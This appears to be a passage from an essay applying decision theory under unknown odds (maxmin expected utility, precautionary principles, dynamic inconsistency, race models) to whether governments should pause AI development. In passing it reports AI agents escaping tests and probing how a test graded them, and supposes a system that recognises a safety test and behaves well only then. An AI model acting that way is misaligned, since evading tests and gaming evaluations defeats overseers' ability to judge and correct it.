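A slowdown could also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a well-controlled superintelligence could protect humanity from asteroids, natural pandemics and other dangerous technologies. This claim is untested. Less advanced AI may make some of these dangers worse. The specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological memo expected it to worsen the danger of human-caused epidemics.

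Late treatments are the hazard that Bostrom's timing models measure, though nobody knows how many deaths AI would prevent.

The controls themselves could be dangerous too. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would restrict some research and track the people able to do it. They could impose sanctions for violations and, if those failed, disrupt a project by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. That may be true, but it assumes that somebody would otherwise build superintelligence and keep control of it, and they think keeping control is unlikely.

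Only some of these hazards belong in the worst case. The running example already subtracts 20 for late medicines and other lost benefits, so including them in the catastrophe would count them twice. But a rival losing control of its AI, a war over enforcement or a permanent dictatorship could plausibly be as bad as −200.

### How much danger would reverse the answer?

Let *q* be the chance that slowing causes a catastrophe worth −200, whether or not AI would have been controllable. Then

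EU(slow) = (1 − *q*) × (80 − 80*p*) − *q* × 200

When *p* is 12%, slowing is worth 70.4 − 270.4*q* and proceeding is worth 64. The two are equal when *q* is 6.4/270.4, or about 2.4%. So someone who follows maxmin expected utility goes back to proceeding once they admit that *q* could be above 2.4%, even if their best guess for *q* is close to zero.

The limit depends heavily on how dangerous AI might be.

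| Highest admissible chance that AI is not controllable | Maxmin expected utility favours slowing while *q* is at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 12% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 37.5% |

These figures assume that the worst views about AI and about slowing can both be true. But people who fear a slowdown often don't fear AI. Suppose the set contains only two priors. On one, the chance of uncontrollable AI is 12% and slowing is perfectly safe. On the other, that chance is 0.4% and slowing is dangerous. Slowing now remains the better choice under maxmin expected utility until *q* on the second prior exceeds about 5.6%. An official who combines the most alarming number from each camp is using a prior that neither camp holds.

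It is hard to say whether 2.4% is a high or low figure for *q*. The closest forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, whose median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow. That figure isn't the chance that a slowdown *causes* a catastrophe, and it leaves out war and dictatorship. But someone who thinks forecasts of AI catastrophe are too poor to rule out 12% can't easily claim to know that *q* is below 2.4%.

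Maximin is less use still, because it treats the options as equally good if each could end at −200.

### Can a principle be cautious without forbidding everything?

The philosopher Daniel Steel describes the critics' argument as a dilemma in which a weak precautionary principle is true but trivial, and a strong one forbids the very precautions it recommends. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he finds most existing replies inadequate.

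The philosopher Per Sandin replies that a precaution is always against some particular danger. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, the precaution is against infection, so the chance of breeding resistant bacteria doesn't count. Steel answers that a hospital deciding how to use antibiotics has no good reason to ignore resistance. Likewise, a government can't justify ignoring China by saying that it is slowing AI as a precaution against loss of control.

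Other defenders say that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. This might seem to favour slowing AI, since a company that builds uncontrollable AI causes harm, while a government that delays a cure only fails to prevent it. But Steel points out that regulating is also an action, so if enforcing a halt started a war, the government would have helped to cause it.

A threshold for plausibility doesn't solve the problem either, because the dangers of the precaution may also exceed it. Suppose a government considers only catastrophes with at least a 1% chance. A 12% chance of uncontrollable AI and a 2.4% chance of a disastrous slowdown would both count, so the principle would still forbid both options. A 5% threshold would remove the conflict, but only because it falls between the two probabilities. The government needs rough probabilities to know that, just as it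 does to apply Gardiner's principle.

Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the danger. According to a review of his book, also called *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet this requirement.

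Boyer-Kassem quotes a version of the precautionary principle that requires people to phase out or restrict any activity that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. This version counts against building advanced AI. It also counts against a halt by one country, since that halt could plausibly lead to a rival losing control of its AI. So nobody can consistently use this version to justify such a halt.

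A supporter could demand stronger evidence by requiring action only if similar failures have already happened on a small scale. AI agents have escaped from tests, so AI would meet that standard. But states have abused surveillance and fought over weapons programmes, so a heavily enforced halt might meet it too.

Milder precautions are easier to justify, because compulsory safety tests, more safety research and the preparations that the AI employees' letter asks for have no obvious route to catastrophe. Consistency therefore limits the precautionary principle without using probabilities, and favours mild measures over a halt. It doesn't show whether mild measures are enough. People may also adjust the principle's wording until the policy they already wanted passes the consistency test.

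### Comparing whole policies

Sunstein himself advises looking at all the effects of a policy instead of one hazard. This answers the objection that worst-case reasoning leads to paralysis, because a rule that ranks the options, such as maxmin expected utility, can't forbid them all. The objection still applies to rules that test each option separately against a fixed standard, such as "never risk a catastrophe".

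But ranking policies by their worst outcomes produces a tie when they can all end in catastrophe, and breaking the tie requires some view about how likely catastrophe is under each. That view doesn't always have to be precise. Suppose a catastrophe were worth −20,000 instead of −200. With *p* at 12%, slowing would then be better as long as *q* was below about 11.9%. When the harm is that great, the policies' other effects hardly matter, and the better policy is nearly always the one less likely to cause the catastrophe. Someone could judge which policy that is without being able to defend a specific value for *p* or *q*.

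So the argument again depends on probabilities, but sometimes only on a judgement that one danger is likelier than another. That is a much more modest claim than an estimate such as "12%", but it is still open to dispute, because someone who expects a reckless rival to take over will rank the two dangers the other way round.

### Munthe's black hole

Another difficulty is that if extinction is bad enough, it seems to justify spending everything we have on making it slightly less likely. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe 2019) compares such risks to black holes that swallow all the time and money near them.

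Munthe, a philosopher who studies the ethics of risk, begins his argument with what he calls a knowledge gap. Anyone who lacks important facts has to decide whether to act anyway or find out more, and how many resources to devote to finding out. Institutions often settle this with a slightly arbitrary rule. A drug regulator, for example, requires a certain kind of trial and then decides, although another trial would tell it more. This is acceptable because at some point deciding matters more than being surer, but it is hard to see what could matter more when the danger is the end of humanity.

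Steel's efficiency condition doesn't prevent this. It requires a government to buy each level of safety as cheaply as possible, but it doesn't set how much safety to buy, so a country could meet the condition and still spend all its money on safety.

Munthe compares the argument for acting on existential risks with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should worship God because even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything we would give up on earth. Häggström had replied that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for hell, and that people who worry about these risks ask for only moderate effort. Munthe answers that a minimum standard of evidence would be another arbitrary threshold, and that people who think the stakes are enormous need to explain why moderate effort is enough.

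I think Häggström is right that the evidence matters. AI agents have broken out of a test, and there is no comparable evidence for hell. But this shows only that AI deserves some attention, not how much. Scher and colleagues leave that question open when they claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They need to say whether 1% is also unacceptable, and what people should give up to reduce the risk from 10% to 1%.

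Munthe suggests two ways to set a limit. One is to identify an option that is *good enough*, after which further precautions become much harder to justify. Suppose people already lived for 300 years and a risky technology might give them 400. They could be very cautious, because their lives would already be splendid. If they lived for only 30 years, perhaps none of their options would be good enough, and caution would be harder to defend. This may explain part of the disagreement about AI. Someone who is satisfied with life as it is has less reason to gamble than someone dying of an untreatable disease. Munthe admits he hasn't worked out what counts as good enough.

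He slightly prefers his other suggestion, to fix end points and exit points in advance. He thinks people are reluctant to start a vast project with no clear plan, and equally reluctant to stop one once started. The exact limits may be a little arbitrary, as long as they are reasonable. This is a practical argument about human psychology, and it doesn't show that stopping at the limit is ideal.

Scher and colleagues list conditions for ending their halt, including a track record of several years in solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They add that leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and unstable relations between countries before ending it. Each addition may be sensible, but together they could prolong the halt indefinitely. A government that took Munthe's advice would set an end date and a short list of tests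 before the halt began, and would need a new decision to continue it.

### When a rival won't wait

The danger of a slowdown depends largely on what rivals do. Two recent models differ greatly on this, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back.

David Tan, a finance researcher, first released his model in December 2025. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two players who can each launch artificial general intelligence. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, *V* the value of the prize, *I* the cost of launching and *D* the harm that a catastrophe does to each player. If the winner takes everything, then

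Value of launching first = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Value of coming second = −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player therefore prefers to launch first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that launching costs 10, the AI has an 88% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each player 200. Each player wants to launch first once the prize is above about 11, but launching has a positive expected value only if the prize is above about 39. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where players launch even though they expect to lose. If a catastrophe cost 2,000, the lower figure would stay the same and the upper one would rise to about 284.

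The incentive to go first grows if each player thinks the other is less careful. If a catastrophe means a loss of 200, a player who believes its own AI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe has an extra incentive of 10 to go first, which equals the entire loss from launching. The players who most fear a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry.

All this assumes that if one player waits, the other launches immediately with the same chance of disaster, in which case waiting prevents nothing. If waiting meant that nobody launched, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out, and a large *D* would be a strong reason to wait. Tan states that the model describes a race already under way. It shows that one side's caution is useless if the other side ignores it, but not that the other side will ignore it.

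### When self-interest favours a pause

In Roussel and colleagues' model, from a May 2026 preprint, one side's pause can make a difference. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If a state that paused wins, its AI is safe. A safe win is worth 1, each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, and *W* measures how much of the prize the loser misses, so when *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.

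A further number, σ, measures how far luck rather than capability decides the winner. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

| Assumptions | Pausing is better if the rival pauses, once *C* is above | Pausing is better even if the rival races, once *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

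In the running example, losing control is twice as bad as controllable AI is good, so *C* is 2. At that value, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races in all three rows. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust" because both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to stop.

A big lead changes this. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and the first row's other assumptions hold, the leader should pause even if the other state races. But the weaker state should still race unless *C* is above about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Pausing is then reasonable for the leader but still leaves everyone in some danger.

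Roussel and colleagues argue that a *C* high enough for a pause is becoming more plausible, citing expert statements, polls and new government institutes. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The evidence cited shows growing concern, but people may be more concerned because they think a catastrophe is likelier. *C* measures only how bad a catastrophe would be, and the model fixes the chance of one at 15%.

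### What unknown odds do to a race

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and find that a higher σ makes pausing more attractive. In their formulas, though, some state always wins, and σ only determines each state's chance of winning. Since the states know those chances, they face risk rather than ambiguity.

The states face ambiguity if they don't know how dangerous racing is. Suppose the chance of losing control is between 0.4% and 12%, *C* is 2, and the other assumptions are the same as in the first row. If its rival pauses, a state that uses the midpoint of 6.2% should race, while a state that follows maxmin expected utility should pause, though pausing is only slightly better for it than racing. If its rival races, either kind of state should race too. So ambiguity aversion can help sustain a joint pause, but in this case it can't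 justify pausing alone.

Worst-case reasoning makes even less difference in Tan's model. If the chance of safe AI is somewhere between 88% and 99.6%, a player who follows maxmin expected utility waits until the prize is worth about 11.4, while one who uses the midpoint goes ahead at about 10.7. Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe has no effect, because that size cancels out of the calculation.

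Tan does use Knightian uncertainty to argue that developers should have to deposit money before launching an AI, and lose it if they launch without independent safety certification. Developers can't tell whether unsafe AI would cause a survivable disaster or the end of humanity, so a penalty for launching it uncertified should discourage launches that could lead to either. He also thinks policymakers should err towards delay, because the losses from delay are "recoverable and finite" while the harm from launching too early has no limit. This is the one-sided reasoning that Sunstein criticises. Deaths during a delay are not recoverable, and a delay could itself end in catastrophe.

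A joint slowdown would remove much of the danger from rivals, but the inspections it requires would give governments more power. Inspections also may not keep the slowdown stable to the end. Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from launching a system, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, a side that sees its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

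He therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize, so that coming second is no longer disastrous. In the example where each side loses 200 in a catastrophe, the side that came second would have to receive about 41% of the prize to remove both sides' reason to launch too early. The winner would have to honor the agreement even after it no longer needed the other side.

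## Can people who dislike unknown odds be exploited?

An agreement to share the prize works only if the winner later keeps its word. People who dislike unknown odds can have similar trouble keeping to their own plans, even without a rival. Critics say this makes them easy to exploit over a series of choices, where ambiguity aversion already looked most vulnerable. If the critics are right, ambiguity aversion is a mistake.

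The critics make three separate claims about people who dislike unknown odds: that they accept a sure loss, that they pass up a sure gain, and that they pay to avoid free information.

The sure-loss objection fails if nobody learns anything between bets. Suppose you follow maxmin expected utility, so you accept a bet only if its expected utility is above zero under every prior in the set. The total expected utility of several such bets is then also above zero under every prior, so they can't add up to a certain loss. Problems arise when you consider related bets one at a time, or when you learn something between bets.

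### Two bets that guarantee a profit

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks people with imprecise credences can't avoid passing up sure gains. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No single number seems right for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so someone might give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

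Let H be any claim with that range, and suppose you care only about money. You know you will be offered bet A and then, straight afterwards, bet B. You will learn nothing about H in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected payoff at 10% | Expected payoff at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

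Each bet has a negative expected payoff for some probabilities in the range, so a maxmin chooser who considers them separately rejects A, then B, and misses the $5 that taking both would have guaranteed.

Someone with a single probability for H can't be in this position. They accept A if the probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Elga claims only that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets, not that everyone should accept both, since a person who is confident in H would rather have B alone. He concludes that perfectly rational people have sharp probabilities.

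The simplest reply is to assess the bets together, working backwards from B. If you have already accepted A, adding B turns a gamble into a certain $5, so you will accept B. If you have rejected A, you will reject B and get nothing. You therefore accept A, because it leads to $5 rather than nothing. Elga lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that allow people to reject both bets, but the rule allows this only if they ignore how accepting A would affect their later choice.

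In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) also argues that an acceptable rule can handle Elga's two bets, but offers a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about how rational people must make a series of choices.

Looking ahead requires knowing which bets are coming. If you reject A and are then unexpectedly offered B, you will reject that too. A person with a sharp probability accepts at least one of the bets without any foresight.

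Elga considers other ways to make the two choices fit together. Rejecting A might narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, which would lead you to accept B. But then your opinion would change without any new evidence, as if putting on a rain poncho made you more confident of rain. Or rejecting A might commit you to accepting B. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She might be offered B after rejecting A, or without ever being offered A. B's payoffs and her beliefs are the same in both cases, so he thinks she can't be rationally required to accept it in one and not in the other.

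This objection does not defeat working backwards, because a maxmin chooser who has rejected A treats B exactly as someone who never saw A would. The objection is a bigger problem for permissive rules, which allow any option unless another is better on every prior. Under such a rule, you may reject A and then reject B, even if you look ahead. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted this consequence, which he thought was unavoidable if rational people could have indeterminate probabilities.

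### How a trader could profit

Turning down $5 is wasteful, but nobody has taken anything from you. A trader can profit only if you learn something between your choices.

Take the three-colour urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Before the draw, "black or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning, while "red or yellow" might have only a 1/3 chance, so a maxmin chooser prefers "black or yellow". Now someone draws a ball and tells you that it isn't yellow. If the urn holds *b* black balls, the chances are

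*p*(red, given not yellow) = 30 / (30 + *b*)

*p*(black, given not yellow) = *b* / (30 + *b*)

Since *b* could be anything from 0 to 60, the chance of red is at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be zero. You now prefer red, so you want to exchange your "black or yellow" ticket for a "red or yellow" one. If the ball had been yellow, the tickets would have been equally good. This is **dynamic inconsistency**, which means making a plan and then preferring to depart from it after learning something the plan already took into account.

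Suppose you start with a "red or yellow" ticket that pays $100. A trader offers to exchange it for a "black or yellow" ticket if you pay a $5 fee. Your lowest expected payoff would rise from about $33 to about $67, so you agree. Someone then draws the ball, and the trader truthfully tells you whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another $5. Your lowest expected payoff would rise from $0 to about $33, so you agree again.

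| Ball | If you had kept your ticket | After trading |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $90 |
| Black | $0 | −$10 |
| Yellow | $100 | $95 |

You are worse off whichever ball it was, and the trader didn't need to know how many were black. The scheme works only once per ball, though, because you are then happy with red and won't trade again. The trader also has to know your preferences and control when you get the news. Few people face a trader like this, but a critic can say that a rational person shouldn't need to rely on not meeting one.

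In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) and *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used similar examples to criticise research on ambiguity aversion. They judge whole series of choices by Gilboa's test, which is whether people would take a choice back. Many people are comfortable with their answers to Ellsberg's questions, but far fewer would be comfortable with the last column of the table. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude, much as Frisch and Baron did, that people are misapplying an everyday habit of caution.

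Their critique covers the smooth model as well as maxmin expected utility. They set aside Bewley's rule and minimax regret.

### Planning around your later self

You can defeat the trader by anticipating that you will change your mind. If you know you will pay to reverse the exchange, you have no reason to pay for it. Economists call this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those you will actually follow.

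*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) shows that consistent planning can describe one person's preferences, at the start, about the whole series of choices. For example, if you would pay to have a later option removed, you must expect to take it when you now think you shouldn't. This responds to the objection that consistent planning seems to treat one person as several selves playing a game against each other.

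Consistent planning can be expensive. In a version of Siniscalchi's example, you get $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, you get either a safe $50, which you have to choose now, or a $100 bet on red or black, with the colour to be chosen after you learn that the ball isn't yellow. The plan you like best is to wait and bet on black, which has a lowest expected payoff of about $67. But you know that you would switch to red after learning that the ball isn't yellow, so waiting is worth only about $33. You therefore take the safe option, which is worth $50. Nobody has exploited you, but you have given up the plan you wanted because you knew you wouldn't follow it.

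The same foresight can make you pay to avoid information. Suppose you can choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" either now or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. Choosing now is worth about $67 and choosing later about $33, so you would pay up to $33 not to be told.

Defenders can compare this to a smoker who throws away a packet of cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because the smoker can't get rid of a physical craving by reasoning, whereas people can change how they reason about uncertainty. Siniscalchi sees an ordinary trade-off between getting useful information and keeping the ability to commit to a choice.

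His own example shows how bad that trade-off can be. You win $100 for correctly naming which of two states is true, and you see a signal that is right 90% of the time. You don't know the prior probability of each state. Committing in advance to follow the signal would raise your lowest expected payoff from $5 to $90. But if you choose after seeing the signal, maxmin expected utility requires you to name the state it doesn't indicate. Under one prior in the set, the indicated state is never true given that signal, so following it might have no chance of winning, while going against it has at least a 5% chance. Choosing this way makes your lowest expected payoff only $10.

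### When free information widens the range

If you assign a single probability to each outcome, free information can't make your decisions worse on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. The information lets you choose the best option for each thing you might learn, instead of one option for every case, and you can ignore what you learn if it doesn't help.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show how this fails when probabilities are imprecise. In their example, urns X and Y each hold ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how many of each color are in each urn. A fair coin toss determines which urn to use, and someone draws a marble from it. You can bet that the marble is black, gaining 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong.

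If you don't know which urn the coin picked, the chance of black is exactly 50%, since half of all the marbles are black. The bet has an expected value of

½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1

and you should accept it. Now suppose someone tells you that the coin picked X. Urn X might hold ten black marbles or none, so the chance of black is anywhere from 0 to 100%. The same happens if the coin picked Y. Philosophers call this **dilation**: a piece of evidence turns a precise probability into a range, as in White's puzzle about the matching coin and ball.

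Whichever urn the chooser learns the coin picked, the bet's expected value could be as low as −1, so a maxmin chooser refuses it and gets 0. A maxmin chooser who foresees this will pay almost 1 unit not to learn which urn it was. By contrast, someone who was sure that X held all the black marbles would want to know. They would bet if the coin picked X and refuse if it picked Y, raising their expected value from 1 to 1.5.

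Bradley and Steele's solution is to leave some pairs of options unranked. Their rule excludes an option only if another has a higher expected utility on every prior. After you learn which urn it is, you may either bet or refuse. They prove that the rule always permits people to accept free evidence. On each prior, the best response to each piece of news remains permissible, so learning might turn out at least as well as it does in Good's theorem.

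But the rule sometimes also permits people to pay to remain ignorant. Bradley and Steele accept this, and ask only that a rule never *require* anyone to avoid free evidence. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better. The drawback is that the rule often doesn't help people choose, and in the running example it permits both options.

### Keeping to the plan

Another answer is to stick to your original plan. If you chose "black or yellow" before the draw, you keep that bet whatever you hear afterwards. The trader then gets at most $5, for an exchange you still think was worth it, and you have no reason to avoid the news. Hedging with Raiffa's coin also requires you to stick to your plan after the coin lands.

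Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people who stick to their plans must let past spending affect their choices. Suppose you can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, you then choose between a $100 bet on red and one on black. With the ticket, your best plan is to choose black, because the ticket and the bet together give you a known 2/3 chance of winning. Without the ticket, your best plan is to choose red. The ticket is worth buying at $30 but not at $40. So when you learn that the ball isn't yellow, you choose black if the price was $30 and red if it was $40, even though the bets are the same and any ticket you bought is now worthless.

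People who keep their plans can reply that they do better over the whole series. They get the $67 plan, while the consistent planner gets less. Elga isn't persuaded. He thinks that if you lose nothing you care about by breaking a plan, "Don't break plans!" makes no more sense as a rule of reason than "Don't break mirrors!"

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff suggest adjusting your beliefs so that you still want to follow your plan. If you had planned to bet on "black or yellow" and learned that the ball wasn't yellow, you would discard every prior on which fewer than 15 of the 90 balls are black. The lowest chance of black would then rise from 0 to 1/3, the same as red's, and you would have no reason to switch. But if you had planned to bet on red, you would keep those priors. Two people with the same evidence could then have different beliefs just because they had made different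 plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think beliefs should depend only on facts.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, also economists, instead restrict the set of priors at the start. If you take the chances of the news from one prior and the chances after the news from another, the combined prior must also be in the set. A maxmin chooser who updates each prior separately then never wants to change the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the three-colour urn fails this condition when the news is whether the ball is yellow. If there are no black balls, the chance that the ball isn't yellow is 1/3. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of red after you hear that the ball isn't yellow is also 1/3. Combining these gives red a chance of 1/9, but you know that a third of the balls are red, so the combined prior isn't in the set.

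If you added the missing combinations anyway, the largest chance of red would be 100%, so "black or yellow" might have no chance of winning, and you would prefer "red or yellow" from the start. You would be consistent because you no longer preferred known odds. Epstein and Schneider's condition works when the news is whether the ball is red, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a theory of rational choice should cover any news that might arrive.

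Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with them that existing models don't show Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He thinks people facing unknown odds should look for robust choices rather than avoid ambiguity. He also thinks robust choices can reasonably depend on context in ways that violate the usual consistency conditions.

A follower of Savage has none of these difficulties, but has to name a probability even when nothing supports one figure over another. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the standard approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. I don't think the examples show that ambiguity aversion is irrational, because a person who looks ahead can avoid both the sure loss and Elga's missed gain. But they do show that it has drawbacks. The most troubling case is Siniscalchi's signal, where someone would go against information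 that is right 90% of the time. That person has a strong reason to commit to a plan beforehand or to use a less pessimistic rule.

### A pause that outlasts its test

No trader can sell a country tickets on the same urn, but a country, too, can make a plan under unknown odds and then depart from it. The following example is invented, and its numbers aren't estimates.

Suppose a government pauses AI development until a new system passes a safety test. Some of its advisers put the chance that AI is uncontrollable at 12% and believe that uncontrollable systems always fail the test and controllable ones always pass. The others put the chance at 9.5% and believe that every system passes. The government treats both views as admissible priors and follows maxmin expected utility. The table uses the utilities from the running example and leaves out the loss of utility from the initial pause, which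 is the same for every plan.

| | Advisers who trust the test | Advisers who don't | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the test* | | | |
| End the pause if the system passes | 88 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Stay slow whatever happens | 70.4 | 72.4 | 70.4 |
| *After the system passes* | | | |
| End the pause | 100 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Extend it | 80 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

Before the test, the government plans to end the pause if the system passes. The system passes, and the government extends the pause anyway, although its plan already covered this result. The worst case for staying slow has changed. At first it was the 12% view, on which the test was very valuable. A pass removes all the danger on that view, so the government now worries that the advisers who never trusted the test are right. If it had given the two views fixed weights and maximised expected utility, it would have ended the pause as planned,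 as long as the view that trusts the test had a weight of at least 5%.

Extending the pause isn't always inconsistent. If researchers discovered after the test that the system had recognised it and behaved well only for that reason, the government would have learned something it hadn't planned for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test graded them, so this kind of discovery is plausible. A new government might also extend the pause because it has different values, which has nothing to do with ambiguity.

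But if officials can predict the extension, so can others. Campaigners who want a permanent halt could propose a temporary pause with an easy exit, expecting the government never to use it. Legislators who would have rejected a permanent halt might then vote for one without realising it. This resembles the trader's scheme, in which you agree to the first exchange because you don't foresee the second. Companies that accepted the pause because of its exit condition would also have little reason to accept another pause.

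Governments could respond in much the same ways as individuals. A government that planned consistently would foresee the extension and value the pause at 70.4, as though it were permanent, so it would have no reason to pay for the test. A government that wanted to keep to its plan could enact a law that ended the pause automatically when the system passed the test. Officials would then have to proceed when they would rather wait, and the law would need an exception for unforeseen evidence that was narrow enough to stop them from reopening every old doubt.

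Siniscalchi argues that removing a later option can be right for a dynamically inconsistent person, because that person wants it removed at the start. The argument is weaker for a country than for a gambler restricting their own later choices, because an old law may bind voters who were too young to have a say in it.

A country also has to decide as a group. Bradley and Steele describe their marble example as a decision by a committee in which one member thinks all the black marbles are in urn X and another thinks they are all in urn Y. If either member could decide alone how to bet, they would want to know which urn the coin picked. But if the committee follows maxmin expected utility, it will refuse the bet after either answer, so both members prefer not to find out. In the pause example, advisers who trust the test have a similar reason to doubt its value, because they won't control what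 happens after a pass.

Choosing a test that the doubters partly accept would help. If they thought it detected even 5% of uncontrollable systems, a pass would lower their estimate from 9.5% to just under the break-even point of about 9.1%, and the government would end the pause as planned. A 5% detection rate is enough only because their estimate starts so close to that point. If they had started at 12%, they would need to think the test detected about 27% of uncontrollable systems.

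## Is public caution about unknown odds, and should governments act on it?

A safety test can end a pause only if the reason for pausing was uncertainty about the danger. Many people who want slower AI may have other reasons, such as distrust of AI companies or fear for their jobs, which no test result would resolve. Psychologists and economists have measured how people react to unknown odds, and their results give some idea of how much of the public's caution could come from ambiguity aversion, the dislike of such odds.

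### When people prefer unknown odds

In Ellsberg's urn problems, people bet on a gain at roughly even odds, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a loss that most forecasters think is unlikely. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann point out that economists often apply theories of ambiguity aversion to losses and rare events, although people's attitudes may be different in those cases.

According to *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Ellsberg noted in his thesis that the usual result might reverse for unlikely events. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) ran two experiments on how people judge changes in stock indices and found four different reactions.

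| | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | People tend to prefer unknown odds | People tend to prefer known odds |
| Loss | People tend to prefer known odds | People tend to prefer unknown odds |

Most people would rather face a known 5% chance of losing $100 than a chance that could be anything from 0 to 10%. But if the loss is likely, many would rather face a chance somewhere between 80% and 100% than a known 90% chance. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015), a survey of the experiments, also found that aversion to unknown odds is common for likely gains, as it is for unlikely losses.

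One explanation is that people who don't know the odds treat them as closer to 50–50 than their best guess. If the best guess is *p*, they act as though the chance were

(1 − λ) × *p* + λ × ½

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far they move towards a half. With a λ of 0.2, a person treats a 5% chance of harm as 14%, which makes them more cautious, and a 90% chance as 82%, which makes them less cautious.

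### What this predicts about AI

For someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, proceeding offers a likely gain and an unlikely loss. Most people dislike unknown odds for both likely gains and unlikely losses, so ambiguity should make this person want to slow down. In the running example, slowing AI is better only if the chance of catastrophe is above 9.1%, so a person whose best guess is 6.2% should proceed if they maximise expected utility. With a λ of just 0.07, they would act as though the chance were 9.3% and choose to slow AI.

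Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely sees an unlikely gain and a likely loss. Unknown odds leave this person some room for hope, so ambiguity should make them slightly *less* cautious. They would still want to slow AI without any ambiguity aversion, because their estimate is far above 9.1%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who answered a survey before and after the Harvard event on AI and extinction. Their median estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% then thought reducing it should be a global priority. With a λ of 0.2, someone whose estimate is 70% acts as though it were 66%.

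Ambiguity aversion best explains the caution of people who think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely but still want to slow AI. It poorly explains the caution of the third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction, if by "high" they mean likely.

Applying these experiments to AI takes some guesswork. The studies that confirmed Ellsberg's suspicion used likelihoods of 10% to 30%, and most estimates of an AI catastrophe are lower. The stakes were also small sums of money. Trautmann and van de Kuilen report mixed results on whether attitudes in the laboratory predict what people do outside it.

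Unknown odds also may not make people more careful when they act as a group. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeded only if its members contributed enough in total. Players following maxmin expected utility would have contributed more when they didn't know the odds, but on average, not knowing the odds made no difference to how much people contributed.

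A survey experiment could test the explanation directly. Researchers could tell one group that experts agree on a 5% chance of catastrophe, tell another that estimates run from 1% to 9%, and ask both whether to slow AI. They could then repeat this with 60% and a range from 40% to 80%. If the usual pattern holds, giving a range instead of a single figure should raise support for slowing AI when the odds are around 5%, and lower it or leave it unchanged when they are around 60%.

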